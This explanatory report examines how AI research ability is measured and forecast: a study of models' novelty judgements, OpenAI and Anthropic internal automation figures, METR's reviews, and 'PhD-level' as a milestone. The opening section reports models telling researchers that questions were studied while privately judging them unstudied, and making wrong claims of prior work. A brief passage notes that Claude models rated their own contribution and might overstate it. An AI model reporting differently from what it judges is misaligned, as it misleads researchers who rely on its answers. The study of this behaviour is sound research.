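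Each model responded to every question in two ways. In one session it answered a researcher who was about to start a project and wanted to know whether anyone had studied the question. In a separate session it saw the same papers and had to give a yes-or-no judgement. Two other AI models sorted the ordinary answers into "studied", "open" and "hedged". The *reporting gap* is

share judged unstudied − share plainly described as open

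GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear, a gap of 90 percentage points. The gaps for the other five leading systems ranged from 30 to 62 points.

One question was whether a model can use a few of a person's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer on whether this had been studied was "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." In the separate test, it classified the question as unstudied and put the probability of an earlier study at 30%.

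Hedging can be reasonable, because most new research closely resembles earlier work. But the models also exaggerated the resemblance. Their answers about the 40 questions included 43 claims that a cited paper answered the question completely or differed in only one core part, such as the method or the setting. Astra checked these claims independently and found 34 of them wrong. When the models checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims, so they could usually recognise the mistake.

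Much of the hedging seems to be caused by the presence of a closely related paper. In another test, Zyskind made open questions by changing one or two core parts of questions that published papers had answered. When he replaced the original paper with one that shared only the topic, hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. He also cites Sternlicht and colleagues (2026), who describe a model that dismissed a new combination of ideas after finding the individual ideas in separate papers. Many successful theses would not count as original by that standard.

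More capable models were not better at reporting that a question was open. Across 22 models that read the same papers, those with higher scores on a general index of ability judged novelty more accurately but had larger reporting gaps. Zyskind largely fixed the problem by building each answer from the model's yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the papers. With this method, the share of Astra's answers that plainly reported a question as open rose from 8% to 95%.

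It is less clear how much harm the hedging does. Zyskind had AI models play researchers who read the answers and decided what to do. After a hedged answer, the models were much more likely to recommend explaining what was new about the project, but they recommended dropping it in only one of 240 cases. Human researchers might be more easily discouraged. The study also relied on AI models to label the answers, and most of the questions were about machine learning.

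The models made the opposite mistake, judging studied questions to be unstudied, when they lacked the right paper. Zyskind gave Astra 40 questions that published papers had answered. When its reading list included the answering paper, Astra judged all 40 to be studied. Without that paper or web search, it judged 32% of them unstudied. Most of these errors were on the 14 questions whose papers it could not recall, and it got 11 of those wrong.

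A good search reduces the first kind of error. When the systems could search the web, they judged between 89% and 99% of Zyskind's constructed questions correctly, with equal weight given to studied and open questions. But a search finds only public work, so it would have missed the work on ART that Mestre's team says it had been doing for four years.

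## How AI companies measure research work in their own laboratories

Most of the research that AI systems do never leads to a claimed discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic use AI agents every day to write code, run experiments and analyse results for their next models, and both published figures on this work in 2026. The figures cover how long the tasks would take a person, how often the agents succeed and how much human direction they need, but not whether the results are new.

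### OpenAI's "intern" and "researcher"

In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first deadline. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

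Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model invents fewer facts when its training text contains no near-duplicate web pages. The researcher tells an agent to train one model with the duplicates and one without, then compare their answers to 1,000 questions. If the task would take a skilled person three days and the agent does it properly, it counts as intern-level work under OpenAI's definition, even if another team got the same result last year. A doctoral student who submitted the same work would have to show that it added to existing knowledge.

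OpenAI describes its goal for March 2028 more loosely, as an automated researcher that works under human supervision to "further progress on deep learning and alignment" (making AI systems act as people intend). The researcher would presumably have to discover some things that OpenAI does not already know, but the goal includes no test of novelty.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern,' and Graded Its Own* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Much of the evidence also measures how heavily researchers use agents. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked. As eWeek pointed out, this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, but it is weak evidence of how many researchers they could replace. An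 agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. All six grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. Agents were better at fixing technical problems. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, and one team stopped holding them.

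### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Those tasks are also much shorter than the "few days" in the definition of an intern.

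A second edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reported how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied even more by type of task. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

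| Kind of task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers stopped asking agents for a kind of code they write badly, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. Researchers might also give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

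The technology writer Ramez Naam prefers a stricter measure, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. In September he read OpenAI's first set of figures as showing that this length had stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he later used the November data to estimate 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

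It may seem odd that agents complete nearly half of three-hour tasks but need tasks as short as 16 minutes to be reliable. Suppose agents failed at a constant rate, so that every extra hour of work brought the same risk. Taking three hours and six hours as the middle of OpenAI's two ranges, a 46% success rate at three hours would imply

0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 21%

at six hours, and the agents would reach 80% on tasks of about 52 minutes. In fact they did better than this on the long tasks and, if Naam is right, worse on the short ones. Length therefore explains only part of the difficulty. The kind of task matters too, and probably also how clearly the researcher describes it.

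An 80% success rate is a demanding standard for research, where people throw away many failed attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time may still save a researcher hours if they can see within a minute that its code doesn't work, but it could waste a week if its mistakes are hard to notice.

These figures have one large advantage over exam scores, because they cover thousands of ordinary jobs that researchers needed done, including some with vague requests or broken tools that an exam writer would remove. But OpenAI did not give the same jobs to doctoral students. The closest thing to a human comparison is a survey, reported by Infobae, in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The survey was small, measured only a preference, and involved an engineer rather than a doctoral student.

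### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. This question is closer to what a doctoral examiner would want to know. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of a model's training, credited people with every core idea they named. The AI had helped put those ideas into practice.

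The answers differed for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report. Pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

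Codex's part was not trivial, just as a supervisor who suggests the change that makes a student's experiment work has contributed to the thesis. But the only evidence is a few people's memories.

Staff still thought they were better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher agreed but was not at all confident this would last, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

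Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement, which researchers often call *research taste*. According to a summary at gentic.news, its best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing the question, because someone has already decided what the session is about. The same summary describes humans as still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

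Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which tests taste in AI safety research, gives a contrasting result. In a weekly news roundup, the blogger Zvi notes that once a shortcut is removed from the test, newer models score worse than older ones, and some score below chance. He suggests that the models may just have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the answers. Judging taste against an answer key has a weakness, because experts disagree about which research is worth doing.

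### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. Three months later, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates research work by level of automation. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% in August.

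In the duplicate web pages example, an agent that only writes the training code is helping with a study that a person leads. If the agent plans and runs the comparison, deals with failures and reports back to a supervisor, it is fair to say that the agent leads the study. Neither case requires the agent to have thought of the question, or the answer to be new.

Anthropic acknowledged that Claude models made the ratings. If a model tends to overstate Claude's part in a project, the index will be too high. That tendency could also change from one model to the next, which would make February and August hard to compare. The rise is so steep that such errors probably do not explain all of it, but 26% is best treated as approximate until people outside the company have rated a sample of the same work.

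The index also doesn't measure the value of the work. Agents make small experiments easier to run, so a laboratory may run many that people would have skipped before. Claude's share of the work could then grow quickly while people still made all the most important decisions.

### Whether research has become faster

If agents do a quarter of a laboratory's research, its models might improve much faster. Anthropic has set a threshold for this, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

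Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, and that it thought the true figure was plausibly above two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read that version and calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

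METR's staff also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty.

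METR's estimate is closer to Anthropic's September finding than it looks. If the pace exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

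The public evidence also has other possible explanations. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If Naam is right, some of the progress may consist of rediscovering methods that a competitor already uses in secret, which would improve Anthropic's models without adding to human knowledge.

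Researchers' own estimates of the effect are far higher. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

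Even an accurate report of a large personal speed-up would not mean that the whole laboratory had sped up as much. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, has examined this problem for Anthropic's growing output of code, using assumptions that some of his colleagues reject. In a simple version, coding takes half of a project's time and agents make it 12 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The project as a whole then becomes

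1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times faster. Even instant coding could only double the speed, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean.

### The same task at each level

The duplicate web pages show how the companies' labels compare with the four meanings of "PhD-level".

| Label | What the system does | Must the result be new? |
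|---|---|---|
| PhD-level: exams | Answers a question about the known effects of duplicate pages | No |
| PhD-level: discussing research | Explains and criticises published experiments on them | No |
| OpenAI's research intern | Runs the comparison that a researcher has specified | No |
| PhD-level: supervised thesis | Extends the comparison to other languages at a supervisor's suggestion, then writes it up | Yes |
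| OpenAI's automated researcher | Looks for better ways to prepare training text, under supervision | OpenAI has not said |
| PhD-level: independent research | Notices that duplicates might matter, designs the study and defends the result | Yes, for the research to count as a contribution |

OpenAI's intern resembles a doctoral student in the middle of a project, after the supervisor has approved the question and the method. Students spend many weeks on work like this, so the comparison has some basis. But a student must also connect several such pieces of work into an argument and convince examiners that it adds to existing knowledge. An intern's task of a few days does not require this.

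It is less clear how much ability the automated researcher would need. If it only had to carry out a longer list of experiments that people had chosen, it would need the same skills as the intern but have to work for longer. If it had to find improvements that OpenAI's staff had not thought of, it would need at least the ability of a student who produces a passable thesis under supervision, and perhaps much more.

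An intern can still produce a new result. If nobody has trained those two models before, the difference between their scores is a new fact, though it may interest only the team that asked for it. OpenAI would have trouble establishing that the result is new, because Anthropic or Google may have run the same comparison without publishing it.

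## Whether PhD-level ability is a reliable forecasting milestone

OpenAI set dates for its research intern and its automated researcher, which makes both of them *milestones*, or stated levels of capability whose arrival people use to date or forecast AI progress. People have used "PhD-level" the same way. In 2024, Murati predicted when AI would reach that level, and Musk thought new physics was only a matter of time once his chatbot had reached it.

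*Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities*, an online essay, recommends choosing specific capabilities that lie on the path ahead, so that people can follow progress and check their forecasts. To be useful for this, a milestone needs four things:

- *One agreed meaning.* People who use the name should have the same event in mind.
- *A datable arrival.* Observers should be able to agree, at least to within a few months, on when it happened.
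- *Resistance to selective reporting.* A company should not be able to bring the date forward by announcing its successes and keeping quiet about its failures.
- *A known link to what comes next.* Its arrival should help people predict what AI will do afterwards.

The first Moon landing had the first three, but people who took it as a sign that Moon bases would soon follow were wrong.

### How well "PhD-level" works as a milestone

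In June 2024, Murati said PhD-level ability for specific tasks was "a year and a half" away, or around the end of 2025. Her limit to specific tasks fits exam scores better than independent research. If she meant exam scores, the milestone came more than a year early, because OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 had beaten people with PhDs on GPQA. The milestone was late if she meant independent research, which the agents in Kirgis's experiment still could not do in 2026.

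Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, argues that definitions matter more as a milestone gets closer. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, she writes, a different definition can easily double or triple the forecast time. The same person might forecast three years under one definition and nine under another.

An AI reaches a given test score on a specific date, but research ability grows gradually and unevenly. The systems in First Proof's June round did not match any single level of mathematician, so nobody could say what day they reached doctoral level.

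It is fairly hard to report exam scores selectively, because outside groups can rerun the tests, but a company can still choose which exam to mention. GPT-6 Astra, for example, looks far above doctoral level on GPQA and much less impressive on Humanity's Last Exam.

The label "PhD-level" is least useful for predicting what comes next. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a similar case with GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built at great expense from realistic tasks in many occupations. GPT-5.2 soon matched industry experts on it, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that people had talked for decades about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, but that not much about the world changed once AI had passed it.

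### How well "the first new discovery" works

People disagree about which AI discovery came first, so a discovery may not be a firmer milestone than the label "PhD-level". The computer program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996. In 2021 the Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby and his colleagues used a Google DeepMind system to find a possible connection between two areas of topology, the study of shapes that can stretch. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that their first conjecture was wrong because it left out a quantity that the AI had picked up but the team had dismissed as noise.

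In October 2024, news reports credited an AI from Meta with solving a century-old "impossible" problem. The system looked for Lyapunov functions, which show whether a system such as a swinging pendulum will stay stable. It found them for 10.1% of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1% for earlier algorithms, and needed a lot of human help. Other candidates for the first AI discovery include Aletheia's answers to neglected Erdős problems and the unit distance counterexample of May 2026. The first discovery could therefore date from any of several years between 1996 and 2026, depending on how much autonomy and importance someone requires.

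RAND expected this kind of disagreement in June 2025, because "useful" and even "novel" are fuzzier words in practice than they seem.

Even a single famous result can have several dates. Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported on 25 November that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the code stated the right problem. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding its prize, so dating the milestone by the prize would put it at the end of 2028 or later.

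The Navier–Stokes problem raises the same difficulty. Quanta Magazine ran the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's announcement, but three months later people had still not fully verified the proof.

Discoveries are also easy to report selectively. Terence Tao complained in September 2026 that AI companies rarely reveal their models' failed attempts (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*). His main concern was that mathematicians learn from dead ends. But without the failures, outsiders also can't tell whether a model solved one problem out of two or one out of 2,000.

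### The arithmetic of first successes

The number of attempts matters because a system that nearly always fails can still succeed once. Suppose it solves any given open problem with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails on all n problems with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

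The table gives this chance for a weak system that solves one problem in a thousand, and for one that is ten times better.

| Problems tried | Weak system (p = 0.1%) | Better system (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 98% | over 99.9% |

If one company tries 4,000 problems with the weak system and another tries ten with the better one, the first company will almost certainly make a discovery and the second probably won't. The weak system would solve four of the 4,000 problems on average, but it would almost certainly fail on any particular problem chosen in advance. The date of a first discovery therefore depends on how many problems a company tries as well as on how good its model is.

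These numbers are realistic. OpenAI's 722 papers came from about 4,000 problems. That model evidently did much better than one in a thousand, but a far worse model would probably still have produced a discovery. About five of Aletheia's answers to 700 Erdős problems appeared to be new. At that rate, Google DeepMind would have had a 7% chance of finding anything new if it had tried only ten problems, and an over 99% chance with all 700.

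The formula also helps explain why the Navier–Stokes proof surprised OpenAI's staff, who had given their model six Millennium problems. If they had thought the model had a 5% chance of solving each problem, they would have been right to bet against any particular one, but the chance that it would solve at least one would have been about 26%.

All of this assumes that the attempts are *independent*, meaning that failure on one problem does not make failure on another more likely. Real attempts are not, because the same model makes all of them, and a weakness that stops it on one problem may stop it on many others.

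For example, suppose all 4,000 problems require a skill that a new model has only a 10% chance of having. It solves 1% of the problems if it has the skill and none if it doesn't. The average chance of solving each problem is still 10% × 1% = 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 98% to about 10%. If the model does have the skill, it will solve about 40 problems. When difficulty is correlated in this way, a first success is less likely, but if one occurs, more will probably follow.

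Differences in difficulty alone do not have this effect. Suppose eight of the 4,000 problems are fairly easy, with a 50% chance each, and the rest are impossible. The average is again 0.1%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5<sup>8</sup>, or 99.6%, slightly higher than before. Erdős's list may have been a little like this, since some of its problems stayed open mainly because few people had tried them.

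Attempts at the same problem are even less independent. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes used the same model and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to The Pioneer, so 10,000 agents had far fewer than 10,000 independent chances to solve it.

A first success is therefore weak evidence of more to come if the attempts are nearly independent, and much stronger evidence if they are correlated. The events of 2026 look more like the correlated case. The unit distance result came in May. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions in ways that proof checkers could verify. OpenAI's 722 papers followed in October. But the companies were also trying more problems with better models, so correlation was not the only cause of this run of successes.

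### What researchers expected in 2023

The largest survey with questions about these milestones took place in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals when AI would be able to do various tasks. A task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. About 250 people gave estimates for each task. The table shows when the combined forecast gave each task a 50% chance of being feasible.

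| Task | 50% chance by | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 | Unclear, though agents could run hundreds of experiments without help |
| Research and write such a paper | 2042 | Unclear: an AI paper passed a workshop's threshold in 2025, but experts rejected both papers in Kirgis's test |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Apparently met in May 2026, with the unit distance counterexample |
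| Solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | 2050 | Apparently met in September 2026, if the Navier–Stokes proof holds |

Both mathematical milestones arrived about 20 years before the 50% dates. The forecast may still have been reasonable, because an event with a 50% chance by 2050 has some chance of happening in 2026. The two results also came from the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics, so they should count as little more than one miss. Still, an error of two decades in a forecast made three years earlier is a poor result for people who work in the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey's peer-reviewed version by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, so an unusual sample probably doesn't explain the error.

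The survey's answers also depended heavily on wording. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability for a certain year. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance in 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined date moved from 2047 to 2116. Neither question used the term "PhD-level", which is vaguer, so forecasts about it would probably vary at least as much.

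### Panels and prediction sites

By 2025 forecasters were more optimistic about mathematics, though not optimistic enough. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make regular forecasts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports 81% for the most confident quarter and 30% for the least confident.

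LEAP also asked about 2027 and 2030. *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, a news summary by Bazir, gives the experts' figure for 2030 as 20%. If that is accurate, an event the panel thought unlikely within five years happened in about one year.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer pointed out to a professional forecaster on the panel that people had solved only one of the seven problems, which seemed like little evidence to base a forecast on. He replied that the question hadn't felt harder to forecast than others, but that only the accuracy of the forecasts would show whether it was.

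The prediction website Metaculus sets a stricter standard in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which asks when an AI "operating independently" will settle one of the problems and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast was December 2035. Only 17 people had made predictions, so the median is weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

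The Riemann proof would satisfy LEAP's wording, because Claude clearly gave substantial help. It probably would not satisfy the Metaculus question even after publication, because Alpöge chose the approach. OpenAI's agents worked with less guidance on Navier–Stokes, but no journal has published their proof. They also followed a route that mathematicians had already found, and people could dispute whether that counts as operating independently. The same proofs could therefore settle LEAP's question and leave the Metaculus question open, although both concern AI and the same set of problems.

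In 2020, the Metaculus user isinlor asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem (*Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI?*). The forecast was 38% in November 2025, but the answer now looks likely to be yes.

Forecasters can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, revised its first report after a reader found that it had misinterpreted a question's framing, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

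### Predictions in words

Some of the best-known predictions did not include probabilities. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to be able to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" that there would be systems able to make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. The small discoveries came on time, and if the Riemann proof counts as significant, the larger ones came at least a year early.

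But the forecast of very small discoveries carried little risk, because Altman had claimed a month earlier that GPT-5 was already making small breakthroughs. OpenAI could also help its forecast come true by paying for more attempts.

Tao made a more specific prediction in 2025, when he told Live Science that within the next few years AI would be able to sweep through the mathematical literature on an enormous scale. He expected "thousands of conjectures suddenly being solved", a few of them high-profile. About a year later, OpenAI had worked through some 4,000 problems and released hundreds of papers, and AI had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. Tao was right about the kind of progress and its speed, although the number of solved problems was still in the hundreds. He was less happy with the result than his earlier comments suggested he would be. By September 2026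 he was comparing the mass solving of problems to strip-mining, and he thought it might destroy the conditions in which new techniques and new mathematicians develop.

In the same article, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether any of these systems had ever told mathematicians something interesting that they did not already know. "And the answer is no," he said. He was describing 2025, so later events do not prove him wrong, but as a forecast his answer would have failed within about a year. By 2026 he accepted that AI had become very good at proving theorems. Buzzard also said that no computer had yet produced a theorem "that no human can prove", which is still true as far as anyone can show.

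In February 2026, Martin Hairer said he had seen no plausible example of a language model with a genuinely new idea or concept. This remark was also about current models, but he used it to make a prediction. A high school student had written to him, afraid that AI would soon make mathematicians useless, and Hairer answered that mathematics was quite "safe". In an interview carried by The Indian Express, he compared some AI answers he had read to papers by a bad undergraduate, who wanders about, writes "and therefore" and prays. Yet he was impressed by how well the models combined known arguments.

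Nine months later an AI had supplied crucial steps in the Riemann proof. Nobody understands the proof well enough to say whether those steps contain a new concept, which would refute Hairer, or only a very long combination of known ones. His colleague Lauren Williams gave a more testable account, dividing mathematical research into finding a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and solving those. First Proof measured only the last part. AI's progress in 2026 was also mostly in that part, so forecasters can learn little from it about the other two.

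RAND's commentary was half right. It predicted that pure mathematics would be the easiest field for AI discovery, because computers can verify proofs, and that it would be hard to determine how much credit a model deserved. But it doubted that AI would deliver an indisputable demonstration any time soon. The Riemann proof came 17 months later, and few people now dispute that it is correct.

Musk's forecast of possible new physics by the end of 2026 is the hardest to score. Strominger's gluon finding is a new result in physics, but someone with a physics degree would probably take "new physics" to mean a new particle, force or theory. Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity would qualify if it were right, but its critics doubt that it is.

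### Whether other research kept up with mathematics

AI progress in mathematics has been years ahead of most of these forecasts, while progress in other areas has been closer to what people expected. For example, in December 2024 Cotra predicted scores for the end of 2025 on several benchmarks. She later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on practically all of them except FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after her prediction.

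In January 2026 she made ten more predictions in five categories. In each category, she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. She scored them in August with help from two AI models.

| Category | Task at 80% | Task at 20% | Progress by August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the year's International Mathematical Olympiad | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Well ahead |
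| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Match a top player at a new strategy game | A bit ahead |
| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour story game | Make a very good ten-hour text adventure | A bit ahead |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Roughly on track |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Roughly on track |

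Several AI systems got a perfect score at the Olympiad in July. Cotra first thought AI had also passed the harder mathematical test, but others objected that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. She decided that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit". Someone who cares about research ability as a whole might judge the result more strictly, because that ability includes explaining results.

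These tasks were easy to specify, and Cotra notes that this makes them easier for AI than most work. They also include nothing outside mathematics that resembles a thesis.

Forecasts about AI research itself are a better comparison. OpenAI met its goal of a research intern in the month it had planned, though only by its own measurements. Its later goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, has become less clear. According to Fortune (2026), this researcher would be able to set its own research questions. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote more modestly that AI might by then do "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside people.

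Other forecasters moved their dates earlier. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that one of its members had moved his estimate for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. Experts on the LEAP panel remained much more cautious about AI as a whole. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, if it comes before 2100. The definition was demanding, requiring the AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts answered before AI companies announced any Millennium proofs, so some may have changed their minds.

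Forecasters have underestimated AI progress outside mathematics too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that experts and professional forecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. AI seems to have exceeded forecasts most clearly where people can check an answer quickly. For most other research, few forecasters asked questions precise enough to score.

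The formula for first successes suggests one reason for the difference. An unreliable system can make up for its failures with more attempts, but attempts cost far more to test in a laboratory than in mathematics. Suppose an AI proposes 4,000 drug molecules, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, and a laboratory test costs $10,000. Testing them all would cost $40 million and yield about four drugs worth pursuing. Lean can reject thousands of bad proofs for little more than the cost of computing.

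### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's *time horizon* avoids the problem of first successes because it uses a success rate. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI. Models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the human completion time at which the model's expected success rate is 50%. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5.

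Everyone can agree on what this number means, and METR runs the tests itself, so companies can't publish only their best results. But METR can measure a horizon only if it has tasks long enough for the model to fail. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the tasks it would fail half the time are longer still, and extending the curve to them is only a guess. METR reached that limit in May 2026, when it estimated the horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

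METR can measure higher levels of ability by adding longer tasks, but these are expensive. To time a 40-hour task, it has to find skilled people, preferably several, who will spend a week on it.

The ceiling has already made one forecast hard to score. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, and noted that METR would need new tasks to measure it. By early March, she thought her estimate was clearly too low. With the existing tasks, METR could not have distinguished a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

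Even an accurate time horizon would be only a partial guide to research ability. Three years of full-time work on a thesis is roughly 5,000 hours, about 300 times METR's present limit. Unlike most of METR's tasks, much of that work also has no answer that a program can check. A system with a 5,000-hour horizon on software tasks might still be unable to choose a good question for a history thesis.

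### Milestones based on what a company could give up

Cotra prefers to define milestones by their consequences. In Planned Obsolescence she asks what would happen to a field if all the people, or all the AI systems, suddenly stopped working. This gives three milestones:

- *Adequacy* comes when AI can make at least some progress without people, however slowly.
- *Parity* comes when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people.
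- *Supremacy* comes when the field would speed up without people.

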